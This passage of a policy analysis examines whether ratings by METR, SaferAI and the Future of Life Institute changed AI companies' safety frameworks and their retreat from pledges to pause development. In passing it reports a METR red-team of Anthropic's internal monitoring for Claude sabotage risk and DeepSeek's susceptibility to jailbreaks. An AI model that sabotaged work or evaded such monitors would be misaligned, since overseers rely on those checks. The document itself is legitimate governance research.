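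That answer would be more convincing if someone outside SaferAI had checked the scores, which Stelling and colleagues reviewed only among themselves. An outsider could rescore G42 and two or three similar companies in a few days. Publishing the reasoning does not address the second problem, because it cannot show how G42 would have scored without SaferAI's help.

METR still has similar ties. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. The conflict of interest is milder because METR does not grade companies, but it still has to decide whether a vague sentence counts as a commitment, and it may work with the company that wrote the sentence.

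### Whom Google DeepMind cites

Google DeepMind has published several versions of its policy, and each of the four below has a footnote listing the work that informed it. In the first version, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind also thanks METR for contributing its expertise.

| Version | METR's work cited | Developers cited | Others cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | The 2023 post on responsible scaling | Anthropic, OpenAI | UK government |
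| 2.0 (February 2025) | The 2023 post on responsible scaling | Anthropic, OpenAI | UK government, Frontier Model Forum |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | The index of published policies | Anthropic, OpenAI | UK government, Frontier Model Forum |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The index of published policies | Anthropic, OpenAI | UK government, Frontier Model Forum |

METR's index exists partly to help people compare policies, so the change in version 3.0 suggests that the staff revising Google DeepMind's policy knew where to find their competitors' policies side by side. But a general footnote cannot show that they changed any particular clause after reading those policies.

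The footnote does not mention SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute in any of the four versions, although both had graded Google DeepMind by the time it published the later versions. G42 credits SaferAI but does not mention the institute in either of its announcements. Anthropic's first policy came too early to cite either organisation's ratings.

These absences are only weak evidence that the ratings had no effect, because a company has reason to thank an adviser but little reason to cite an organisation that gave it a C. Someone at Google DeepMind may have worked through SaferAI's criticisms line by line without the footnote reflecting it. Still, the acknowledgements provide direct evidence that advice from METR and SaferAI had influence, but no direct evidence that any organisation's grades did.

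### From comparing policies to informing rules

Reviewers can also reach developers indirectly by helping the people who write the rules. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies already did or promised, collecting relevant excerpts from the companies' public documents for each measure. Two of the eight authors, Lily Stelling and Siméon Campos, also worked on SaferAI's ratings.

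Such a document could help officials show that a proposed rule was practical, or help a developer find wording that might satisfy the regulator. Either use would make policies more alike.

Some of the same people graded policies and compared them with draft rules, but this overlap in authors doesn't show that they wrote the rules. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting of the safety chapter, with six vice-chairs. None of the three was an author of the mapping report. The report appeared a day after the Commission released the final Code, so any influence on the Code's text would have had to come from earlier versions of the report or from conversations.

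### Copying directly from other developers

Developers may also have had little need for reviewers, because they could read one another's policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before METR's first comparison, so developers that wrote policies later could use them as models.

Anthropic wanted other companies to build on its policy. When it announced the policy, it hoped to provide "useful inspiration" to them, and it again offered the document as a prototype in a later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In prepared remarks for the UK AI Safety Summit, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries build on each other's ideas. Google DeepMind's footnotes list Anthropic and OpenAI beside METR, which also fits the view that developers draw on each other's work.

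G42's policy contains a more specific sign of copying. It has four numbered levels of deployment safeguards and four of security. Google DeepMind's first policy also had a numbered scale for each, whereas METR's five components include no such scales. Google DeepMind dropped its deployment levels on 4 February 2025, two days before G42 announced its policy. If G42 was copying, it copied an outdated version, and the two companies' policies became less alike in that respect.

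Copying and advice are hard to tell apart even here. METR and SaferAI both helped G42, and METR had already compared Google DeepMind's policy with others, so an adviser could have recommended the numbered levels. The origin of G42's promise of annual external reviews is equally uncertain. The promise resembles the yearly audit in METR's example for pre-frontier developers. That example is undated but refers to work from December 2024, so METR may have written it before, during or after its work with G42. SaferAI also scores companies on external audits and could have suggested the reviews. G42's early drafts, or the people who worked on them, could probably settle both questions.

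## What developers changed after low scores

Companies thank the organisations that advise them but not the ones that grade them. We therefore have to look for an effect of low scores by comparing what a company published before and after it received one.

### Six companies and the UK's list

The earliest scores date from October 2023. Shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which contains 42 recommended practices in nine categories. On the same day, six companies published accounts of their own safety practices at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared these accounts with the government's list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*.

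Fifteen researchers took part in the scoring. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it possibly met and none for each it did not meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people scored and checked each item.

| Company | Score, October 2023 | Grade | First safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | September 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | By August 2024 |
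| Microsoft | 75% | C | By March 2025 |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | December 2023 |
| Amazon | 58% | E | By March 2025 |
| Meta | 48% | F | By March 2025 |

One of the government's categories, responsible capability scaling, roughly amounts to having a safety policy. Only Anthropic had published one. Google DeepMind was still preparing its policy, OpenAI had announced one but not released it, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished document. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called publication a particular priority and hoped their comparison would encourage a "race to the top".

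All five of the other companies eventually published a policy, but the order does not suggest that low scores hurried them. OpenAI was first, and it had been working on its policy before the review came out. Meta and Amazon had the worst scores and took more than a year, publishing around the Paris deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Microsoft took about as long, although it scored as high as Google DeepMind.

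The scores also depended on how well a company had answered the government. Anthropic lost points mainly on data controls, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data, not training data in general. Amazon's answer was short. Both companies could have scored higher by writing better answers.

None of the six met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. By May 2025, Anthropic's policy said the company would replace a deployed model with a less capable one if its safeguards were inadequate. That filled part of the gap, but it came a year and a half after the review, and there is no sign that the review prompted it.

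### xAI: a first policy, then looser promises

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024 and gave xAI 0 out of 5. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that xAI had published almost nothing about risk management (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). He hoped the company would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update its grade.

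xAI (2025) released a draft policy in February that applied only to models not yet in development. In July, SaferAI gave the company a score of 18%. According to TIME, xAI and Meta had improved their scores the most.

The score of 0 may have prompted xAI to act quickly, but the company had also promised in Seoul to publish a policy by February 2025. A company that starts with no policy can gain points from almost any document, so the rise from 0 to 18% shows that xAI had written down a plan, but not that its models had become safer.

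In the draft, xAI promised an updated version within three months, by 10 May. It missed that deadline, as the watchdog group the Midas Project pointed out (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July, the Future of Life Institute advised xAI to bring its draft up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. xAI finished the policy on 20 August (xAI, 2025), five weeks after that advice and more than three months after its own deadline.

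xAI weakened some of its promises in the finished version. In the draft, it had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that in the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of what it publishes. xAI had also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but changed this to say that it "may notify" them.

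The August version of xAI's framework was firmer about thresholds than the draft. However, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the framework's two numerical limits nearly meaningless. The critique also points out that xAI did not say whether it had met its limit on answering restricted questions.

SaferAI's score for xAI then fell from 18% to 16%, barely more than the normal variation between two rounds of scoring. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point over the same period, although Stelling and colleagues list only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their policies during the analysis. Anthropic released the next version of its policy later, while the researchers were writing the paper.

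The next two versions followed the law closely. xAI (2025) updated its policy on 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complied with the law. In August, xAI had described a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but in December it adopted California's definition, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. xAI would have had no reason to choose a threshold of 50 if it had been responding to SaferAI.

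On 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced this version with one modelled on the EU's Code of Practice. The new version cites the Code in its footnotes, adopts the Code's four main risk categories and commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year. In the passages on how xAI decides whether a risk is acceptable, a promise to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" replaces the two numerical limits. Both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had been asking for measurable thresholds, so xAI gave up something the raters wanted while moving closer to the regulator's format.

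The raters missed some of these changes. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave its experts xAI's August 2025 policy, although the December version had been out for five months. The experts lowered xAI's grade for its policy from D+ to D. Developers have less reason to revise a policy for a better grade if the graders may still be reading the old version.

### Meta: a better score and a better rank

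In October 2024 SaferAI called Meta's risk management "very weak" and gave it a score equivalent to 14%. Meta then published its first safety policy, and in July 2025 SaferAI gave it 22%, a figure that MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) also reports. Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high the year before.

Meta gained its eight points in the period when it first wrote down its plans. Campos's comment in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) suggests a simple reason for such gains, which is that companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans".

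Meta also moved from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index between December 2025 and July 2026.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the last two surveys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | Both |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | Both |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | Both |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | July 2026 only |
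| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | Both |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | Neither |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | December 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | Neither |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 | Did not answer in 2026 |

Meta would have come fourth in July 2026 even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. Meta's gain of 0.22 points is also small compared with the changes in DeepSeek's score, which rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55. DeepSeek published no safety policy and answered neither survey.

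During this period, the institute changed its panel from six experts to eight and then to seven, and raised the number of indicators from 33 to 35 and then to 37. In December 2025, the experts also praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation requires. A change of a few tenths of a point in a company's score may therefore not be due to anything the company did.

Meta published a second version of its policy in April 2026, with new provisions on losing control of a model, and the institute found that Meta had carried out more internal and external tests. The experts raised the policy's grade from D+ to C-. But they also noticed that Meta's attitude to risk had shifted after a leadership reshuffle, and new managers with different views could have made the same changes regardless of any index.

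### Google DeepMind: a dispute and a less detailed policy

Google DeepMind's score from SaferAI fell from about 28% in October 2024 to 20% in July 2025. A spokesperson told TIME that the reports from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts".

This is a fair complaint about SaferAI, which by then based its ratings only on safety policies. Campos agreed that Google DeepMind did some good safety research, but said it made few solid commitments. The complaint is weaker against the institute, which considers much more than the policy and still gave the company a C-.

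If Google DeepMind had wanted a higher score from SaferAI, it could have written more of its existing work into the next version. Version 3.0 came out two months later, and Stelling and colleagues found that it had lost detail in several places:

- Version 2.0 named three internal councils that would oversee decisions. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".
- The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research no longer includes the example of doubling the rate of progress seen in 2020–2024.
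- Two separate thresholds for cyberattacks became one, without the earlier numerical benchmarks.
- A list of what the company would monitor after release, including attempted misuse and further test results, became the general phrase "post-market monitoring".

Version 3.0 also let Google DeepMind consider its competitors' models when deciding whether a risk was acceptable. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's scores on the criteria that these changes affected, but its total was still 20%. Either other parts of the policy had improved or the losses were too small to change the total after weighting. A developer can therefore make its promises less specific without visibly changing the total that journalists report.

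The Future of Life Institute's experts viewed the policy differently, raising its grade from D+ in July 2025 to C+ in December, after version 3.0 appeared. Some of that rise may be noise, since OpenAI's policy also went from C to C+ although OpenAI had not revised it since April. Still, a company that looked at both ratings would have had trouble telling whether its revision had succeeded.

Google DeepMind disputed the institute's report, but by December it had completed the institute's survey and shared details of its whistleblowing policy. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited this as an example of progress in an interview for *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025).

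### Anthropic: a late change at the top of the table

Anthropic has led every SaferAI rating, but its score fell from 44% (2.2 out of 5) in October 2024 to 35% in July 2025. One reason was that it removed a commitment from its policy only days before releasing the Claude 4 models. Anthropic had promised to have protections against insider threats, such as an employee stealing a model's weights, by the time it released models that capable.

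Campos called this "very bad process". A promise like this is most useful when a company is about to release a model and waiting would be inconvenient, so changing it then defeats much of its purpose. Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment.

We can't tell how much of Anthropic's nine-point drop came from this change, because SaferAI had also made its method more detailed. Anthropic still ranked first in July 2025, two points ahead of OpenAI. The top company can weaken a promise and keep its rank as long as the others are far enough behind or have not improved.

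Anthropic is also the clearest case of a company doing what a rater asked. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised it to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. By December Anthropic had shared more details with the institute and promised to release a public version soon. The July 2026 index lists Anthropic and OpenAI as the only two of the nine companies with published whistleblowing policies.

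The institute asked Anthropic to match a standard set by OpenAI's policy, which was partly the result of a press scandal. The institute notes that OpenAI published the policy only after journalists revealed that the company had been using highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising a former employer.

### What became of the 2025 recommendations

The institute gave each company a list of recommendations in July 2025 and another in December. The table compares several of these recommendations with what the institute found a year after the first list.

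| Recommendation in 2025 | Companies that received it | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic published one. Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed some details. xAI had not published one. |
| Make thresholds measurable | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | The first three still relied mainly on descriptions. xAI had just removed its numerical limits. |
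| Use more independent auditors or evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Anthropic promised outside reviews of its compliance and risk reports. The experts found almost no truly independent review of safety tests anywhere. |
| Publish a safety policy | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None had done so. |
| Answer the survey | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Only Meta did. |

The companies mostly followed the recommendations that were easiest to carry out, as Chatterji and Toffel's argument about low-cost improvements would lead us to expect. Answering a survey takes some staff time, and a company that already has an internal whistleblowing policy only has to publish it. Measurable thresholds are harder to set, because someone has to decide which test result is too dangerous, and the company may later have to delay a release because of that decision.

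Even thresholds changed somewhat. Meta's new policy uses benchmark results to decide whether a model might pose a high risk of cyberattacks, but it does not disclose comparable figures for chemical and biological weapons, which the experts considered a serious omission. OpenAI had not updated its policy since April 2025, so neither rater's advice could have influenced its text in that time.

Anthropic's outside reviews are also weak evidence that it responded to low scores. Its earlier policy already promised a third-party review about once a year, though only of whether the company had followed its procedures. The reviews of its risk reports go further, but the institute's experts still complained that Anthropic had no independent audit of its safety tests.

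### Companies that ignored their grades

SaferAI's first ratings covered six companies and labelled both Mistral and Meta "very weak". Meta published a policy within a few months. Mistral still had no public policy in July 2026, when it came last in the institute's index, and it didn't answer the survey. The experts found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI, so a low grade from people who worry about those risks may not have troubled them. Mistral may also have written a framework for the EU's regulator without publishing it, since it supported the Code of Practice, which rarely requires publication.

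DeepSeek received its first grade, an F, in July 2025. The institute told it to develop and publish a safety policy and to fix its models' extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In December the institute reported that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about risk and that the company had contributed to technical standards. DeepSeek still had no published safety policy in July 2026.

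Z.ai was more cooperative, answering the last two surveys and letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. But it has not published the policy it promised in Seoul, although the institute has asked for it three times. The institute suggests that Chinese regulation gives companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud less reason to make the kind of voluntary commitments that American companies make.

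Most companies responded in more than one way, so several appear more than once in the next table.

| Response | Cases | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Filled a gap | xAI's and Meta's first safety policies; Anthropic's whistleblowing policy | SaferAI's scores for xAI and Meta rose by 18 and 8 points. The institute raised Anthropic's governance grade from B- to B. |
| Rewrote the policy more loosely | xAI in August 2025; Google DeepMind in September 2025 | xAI lost two points with SaferAI, and Google DeepMind's total did not change. |
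| Disputed the measure | Google DeepMind in July 2025 | SaferAI kept its score at 20%. |
| Answered the survey | Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025; Meta in 2026 | Google DeepMind's and Meta's index scores rose, while Anthropic's barely moved. |
| Ignored the rating | Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | All three had an F or a D- in July 2026. |

### Whether the ratings caused the changes

The studies of polluters could compare rated companies with similar unrated ones. Nobody has set up such a comparison for AI developers, but SaferAI's first ratings allow a rough one because they covered only six of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

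Three of those six (xAI, Meta and Mistral) had no safety policy when SaferAI rated them. Two of the three had one by March 2025, when METR (2025) counted twelve policies. Of the fourteen signatories that SaferAI did not rate, seven had a policy by then, though at least one of them, Magic, had published it before the ratings. The share is higher among the rated companies, but it would have been one out of three if xAI had finished its draft a few weeks later.

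These numbers are far too small to rule out an effect of ratings, but many companies published policies around that time without having received a SaferAI score. Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA had not been in the 2023 review either. The Seoul deadline is enough to explain all of these cases, including xAI and Meta.

SaferAI's scores from before and after July 2025 are also hard to compare because the method changed. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes the original system, which gave grades out of 5 and counted anything above 4 as strong. The later method ignores research papers. This would tend to lower the scores of companies that publish many of them, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and both companies lost points.

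Chance may also have contributed. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores started high and fell, while Meta's and xAI's started low and rose. Random error in ratings produces this pattern because the highest scores usually reflect some good luck and the lowest some bad luck. Chance can't explain xAI's zero, which reflected a lack of documents, but it could explain a few points elsewhere.

The law is the most serious alternative to low scores as an explanation for changes after mid-2025. The EU released its Code a week before SaferAI and the institute published their ratings on 17 July 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. MLex reports that SaferAI scored companies partly against the Code, so a company that rewrote its policy only to satisfy the EU would probably have raised its SaferAI score anyway.

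In some cases, the timing and wording of a change favour one cause over another.

| Change | Last rating before it | Other possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's draft, February 2025 | SaferAI, October 2024 | Seoul deadline, the same month | The timing fits both causes. |
| xAI's finished policy, August 2025 | SaferAI and the institute, July 2025 | xAI's own missed deadline | xAI had promised this version before the July ratings. |
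| xAI's revision, December 2025 | The institute, December 2025 | SB 53, two days later | xAI cites the law and uses its definition of a catastrophe. |
| xAI's revision, June 2026 | The institute, December 2025 | The EU's Code | xAI cites the Code and uses its categories. |
| Anthropic's whistleblowing policy | The institute, July and December 2025 | SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Anthropic promised publication after the institute asked for it. |
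| Meta's survey answers, spring 2026 | The institute, December 2025 | New leadership | The institute had asked for them, and no law did. |

The evidence that the law led to the changes is strongest for xAI, which names its sources. The standards it lists include American and international guidelines for managing AI risk, but it doesn't list any rater.

The institute's influence is easiest to see in its survey, because companies have no reason to fill it in except that the institute sends it to them. Tegmark told Kulp that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, noting that four of the five American companies now replied. Tegmark runs the index and has an interest in its success, but anyone can check which companies replied. Four American companies still replied in 2026, because Meta started answering just as xAI stopped.

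Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is more important because employees and outsiders can use it. The sequence of request, promise and publication is good evidence that the institute had some influence, but we don't know whether Anthropic had already planned to publish the policy before July 2025, or reviewed it while preparing for California's new law.

### How to tell the causes apart

The simplest improvement would be for SaferAI to rescore the October 2024 policies with its current criteria, which would show how much of each company's rise or fall came from the new method. Stelling and colleagues have already compared two versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's policies in this way. The changes they report for both companies are mostly losses, even though both had received low scores shortly before. However, their tables focus on weakened commitments, and a full comparison would also include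 improvements.

Changes that a rater asks for but no law requires are worth watching for the same reason as Meta's survey answers. Small developers could also provide useful evidence, because SB 53 does not require them to publish a policy. If a company that was below the law's revenue limit and did not sell its models in Europe improved its policy soon after a low score, legal requirements would be a much less likely cause.

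SaferAI could run an experiment by withholding a random half of its suggestions for improvement for a year, then comparing how often companies improved on each half. Twelve companies are too few for a good experiment, but 780 scores might be enough to detect a fairly large effect, even though one company's scores tend to move together. Companies would go without some useful advice for a year, and they might guess part of it from the scores. The experiment would also measure only the effect of the suggestions, since every company would still receive its grade.

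People inside the companies could more quickly settle whether a rating led to some of the changes. Dated comments on a draft would show whether somebody added a paragraph because of a rating or because a lawyer asked for it. Former employees could say whether executives ever discussed the grades. Companies could also publish a list of changes with reasons, as Stelling and colleagues recommend. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and explained why at length, but xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for the weaker passages in their 2025 policies.

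## Whether comparison kept the commitment to pause

A promise to stop developing a model is probably the hardest promise in a safety policy to keep, because a company that keeps it may fall behind its rivals. That makes it a good test of whether comparison creates a norm. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve policies. If developers regarded the promise as normal by then, withdrawing it should have harmed a company in some way. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute concluded that four of the eight (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

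### How the promises changed

Anthropic made the first such promise in September 2023. It wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The other three companies made their own promises over the next year and a half.

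| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if the required safeguards are not ready | February 2026: promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model that is still at the Critical level after safeguards | April 2025: still halts at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, but may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
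| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards are late | February 2025: following its own policy may depend on whether other developers do the same. September 2025: may consider competitors' models when judging risk |
| Meta | February 2025: stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | April 2026: a second policy, after which the institute lists Meta among the companies that retreated |

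OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made these changes before METR's December count, and METR still credited both with a commitment to halt development. Since October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy had also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Meta's first policy applied its critical threshold only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model can hardly meet that test if a competitor's model would enable the catastrophe too. By December 2025, all four promises already depended in some way on other developers, so METR's count of eight out of twelve overstates the strength of the norm.

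The companies that gave reasons gave similar ones. OpenAI argued that a rival's release without safeguards would raise the risk to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers provided similar protection. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. The institute's summary doesn't quote the passages the institute objects to or report a reason for Meta's change.

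### Anthropic's case for dropping its promise

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic blames a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

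Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the protections that Anthropic had planned for its most dangerous future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND calls its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

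Anthropic says it could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic's statements about its rivals matter most for judging the effect of imitation. It counts their response to its policy as a success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months and some companies built similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as the leader, but the documents do resemble each other. Despite this resemblance, it didn't trust the other companies to stop if it did. Anthropic mentions neither METR's comparison nor any rating in explaining its decision.

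Anthropic's case has two weak points. The company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it found the one demanding level of safeguards it had put in place feasible at a reasonable cost. It therefore gave up its promise before the promise had forced it to pause. In its defence, changing a policy early is better than changing it days before a release, which SaferAI's founder criticised Anthropic for doing in 2025.

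*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, stresses that the new policy dropped the pause commitment but lowered none of Anthropic's existing mitigations. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals it will grade itself against. It describes those goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

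### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic retains some promises about delay in an appendix. They apply to models it calls highly capable, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
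| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

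None of these promises requires a delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them has poor safeguards. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which an outsider would most want a developer to stop. A model that could help make biological weapons wouldn't trigger a delay either, unless it was also highly capable as Anthropic defines it.

Anthropic's older policy required it to stop unless it could justify an exception, but it may now continue unless the evidence about its competitors requires a delay. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

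Anthropic did put some conditions on using its rivals as a reason to continue. If it judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and relies partly on the argument that its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic revised the policy again in April and July, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

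### How two careful companies can both become less careful

OpenAI's clause on competitors sensibly guards against a race to the bottom by requiring OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival. Standards could still fall, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose companies A and B both have filters that let through 10 of every 1,000 harmful requests. Each may loosen its filters if the other's are worse, as long as its own stay at least 5% better. Neither can see the other's internal tests, and each overestimates the other's failures by 25%. This error is easy to make because a company knows all of its own unpublished precautions but few of its rival's.

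| Move | Company | Its estimate of the rival's failures per 1,000 | Its own failures after loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 2 | B | 14.8 | 14.1 |
| 3 | A | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| 4 | B | 20.9 | 19.9 |

After two moves each, B lets through twice as many harmful requests as it did at the start, and A lets through almost as many as B. At every step, the company that moves believes it is the more careful of the two.

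With accurate information, neither company could have made the first move. The slide starts only if each overestimates the other's failures by more than about 5%. Better public evidence about safeguards would therefore make these clauses safer, and outside reviewers could help supply it. But A couldn't learn from a comparison of policy texts how many requests get past B's filters.

Accurate information doesn't help if a third company, C, really is careless. If C lets through 50 requests in 1,000, A and B can both raise their rates to 47.5 in 1,000 without breaking their rules.

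The Frontier Model Forum replies that fixed thresholds penalise the careful developer. Suppose that, in the example, people send A a million harmful requests a year and 10,000 get through. If A pauses and all those people switch to C, 50,000 get through, so A has lost its customers and the world is less safe.

This reply works only if C already offers an equally dangerous model and A's users go there. If A is ahead of everyone else, pausing keeps a dangerous capability out of circulation, which is why Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead. If A's users switch to B, which is as careful as A, the pause does no harm. The calculation also leaves out the possible benefits of pausing, such as giving A time to improve its filters or sending a warning that regulators take seriously.

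### Criticism of the retreat

Anthropic lost some trust among people who follow AI safety because of its decision. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself, and had asked to be held to it.

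In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" If other developers reason this way, each withdrawal makes the next one easier. The order of events fits this, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added their exceptions before Anthropic dropped its promise, and Meta revised its policy two months afterwards. But all four faced the same competition, which could have led each to the same decision separately.

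The Future of Life Institute's panel accused the companies of moving the goalposts and said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One of its members, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The institute told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats from their commitments to pause, but didn't include this in its main recommendations to OpenAI or Meta.

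These critics aren't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and several members of its panel share its concerns. The institute's Max Tegmark told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. If so, the effect was too weak to keep the pause commitments in place.

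### Better grades after a weaker promise

The institute's grades for safety policies rose at all four companies between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026, even though the panel grading them was very worried about AI risk.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Rise in grade points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- | 0.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | 0.7 |
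| Meta | D+ | C- | 0.4 |

Some of the rise in Meta's grade may only reflect the changes in the institute's panel and indicators. OpenAI's grade rose by 0.3 without any change to its policy, and Meta's rose only slightly more.

Google DeepMind's grade rose to C+ in December 2025 and then fell back to C. The drop may reflect the company's retreat from its commitment to pause, but a change of one step could also be noise.

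Anthropic is the clearest case because its grade rose by two steps even though it dropped its best-known promise. The panel probably gave it credit for other parts of the new policy, which added regular risk reports and rules for outside review. The institute's website praises Anthropic's "comparatively detailed safety framework with commitments for third-party audits". These are real improvements that a fair grader would count. Because a single grade covers the whole policy, it could have risen even if the experts agreed that Anthropic deserved a much lower mark for its treatment of pausing.

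Readers therefore can't use the grade to judge whether a company will stop when its safeguards aren't ready. The institute also gave Anthropic's managers conflicting messages. Its first recommendation was to restore the pause commitments, but its grade made the new policy look better than the old one. Journalists and investors are more likely to repeat the grade than the recommendation.

Anthropic might have received a B or higher if it had kept its promise to pause, but the published grades can't show whether backing away from the promise lowered its grade. The institute could make such effects visible by grading pause commitments separately. It could also ask the same experts to grade the old and new versions of a policy side by side.

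### OpenAI paused anyway

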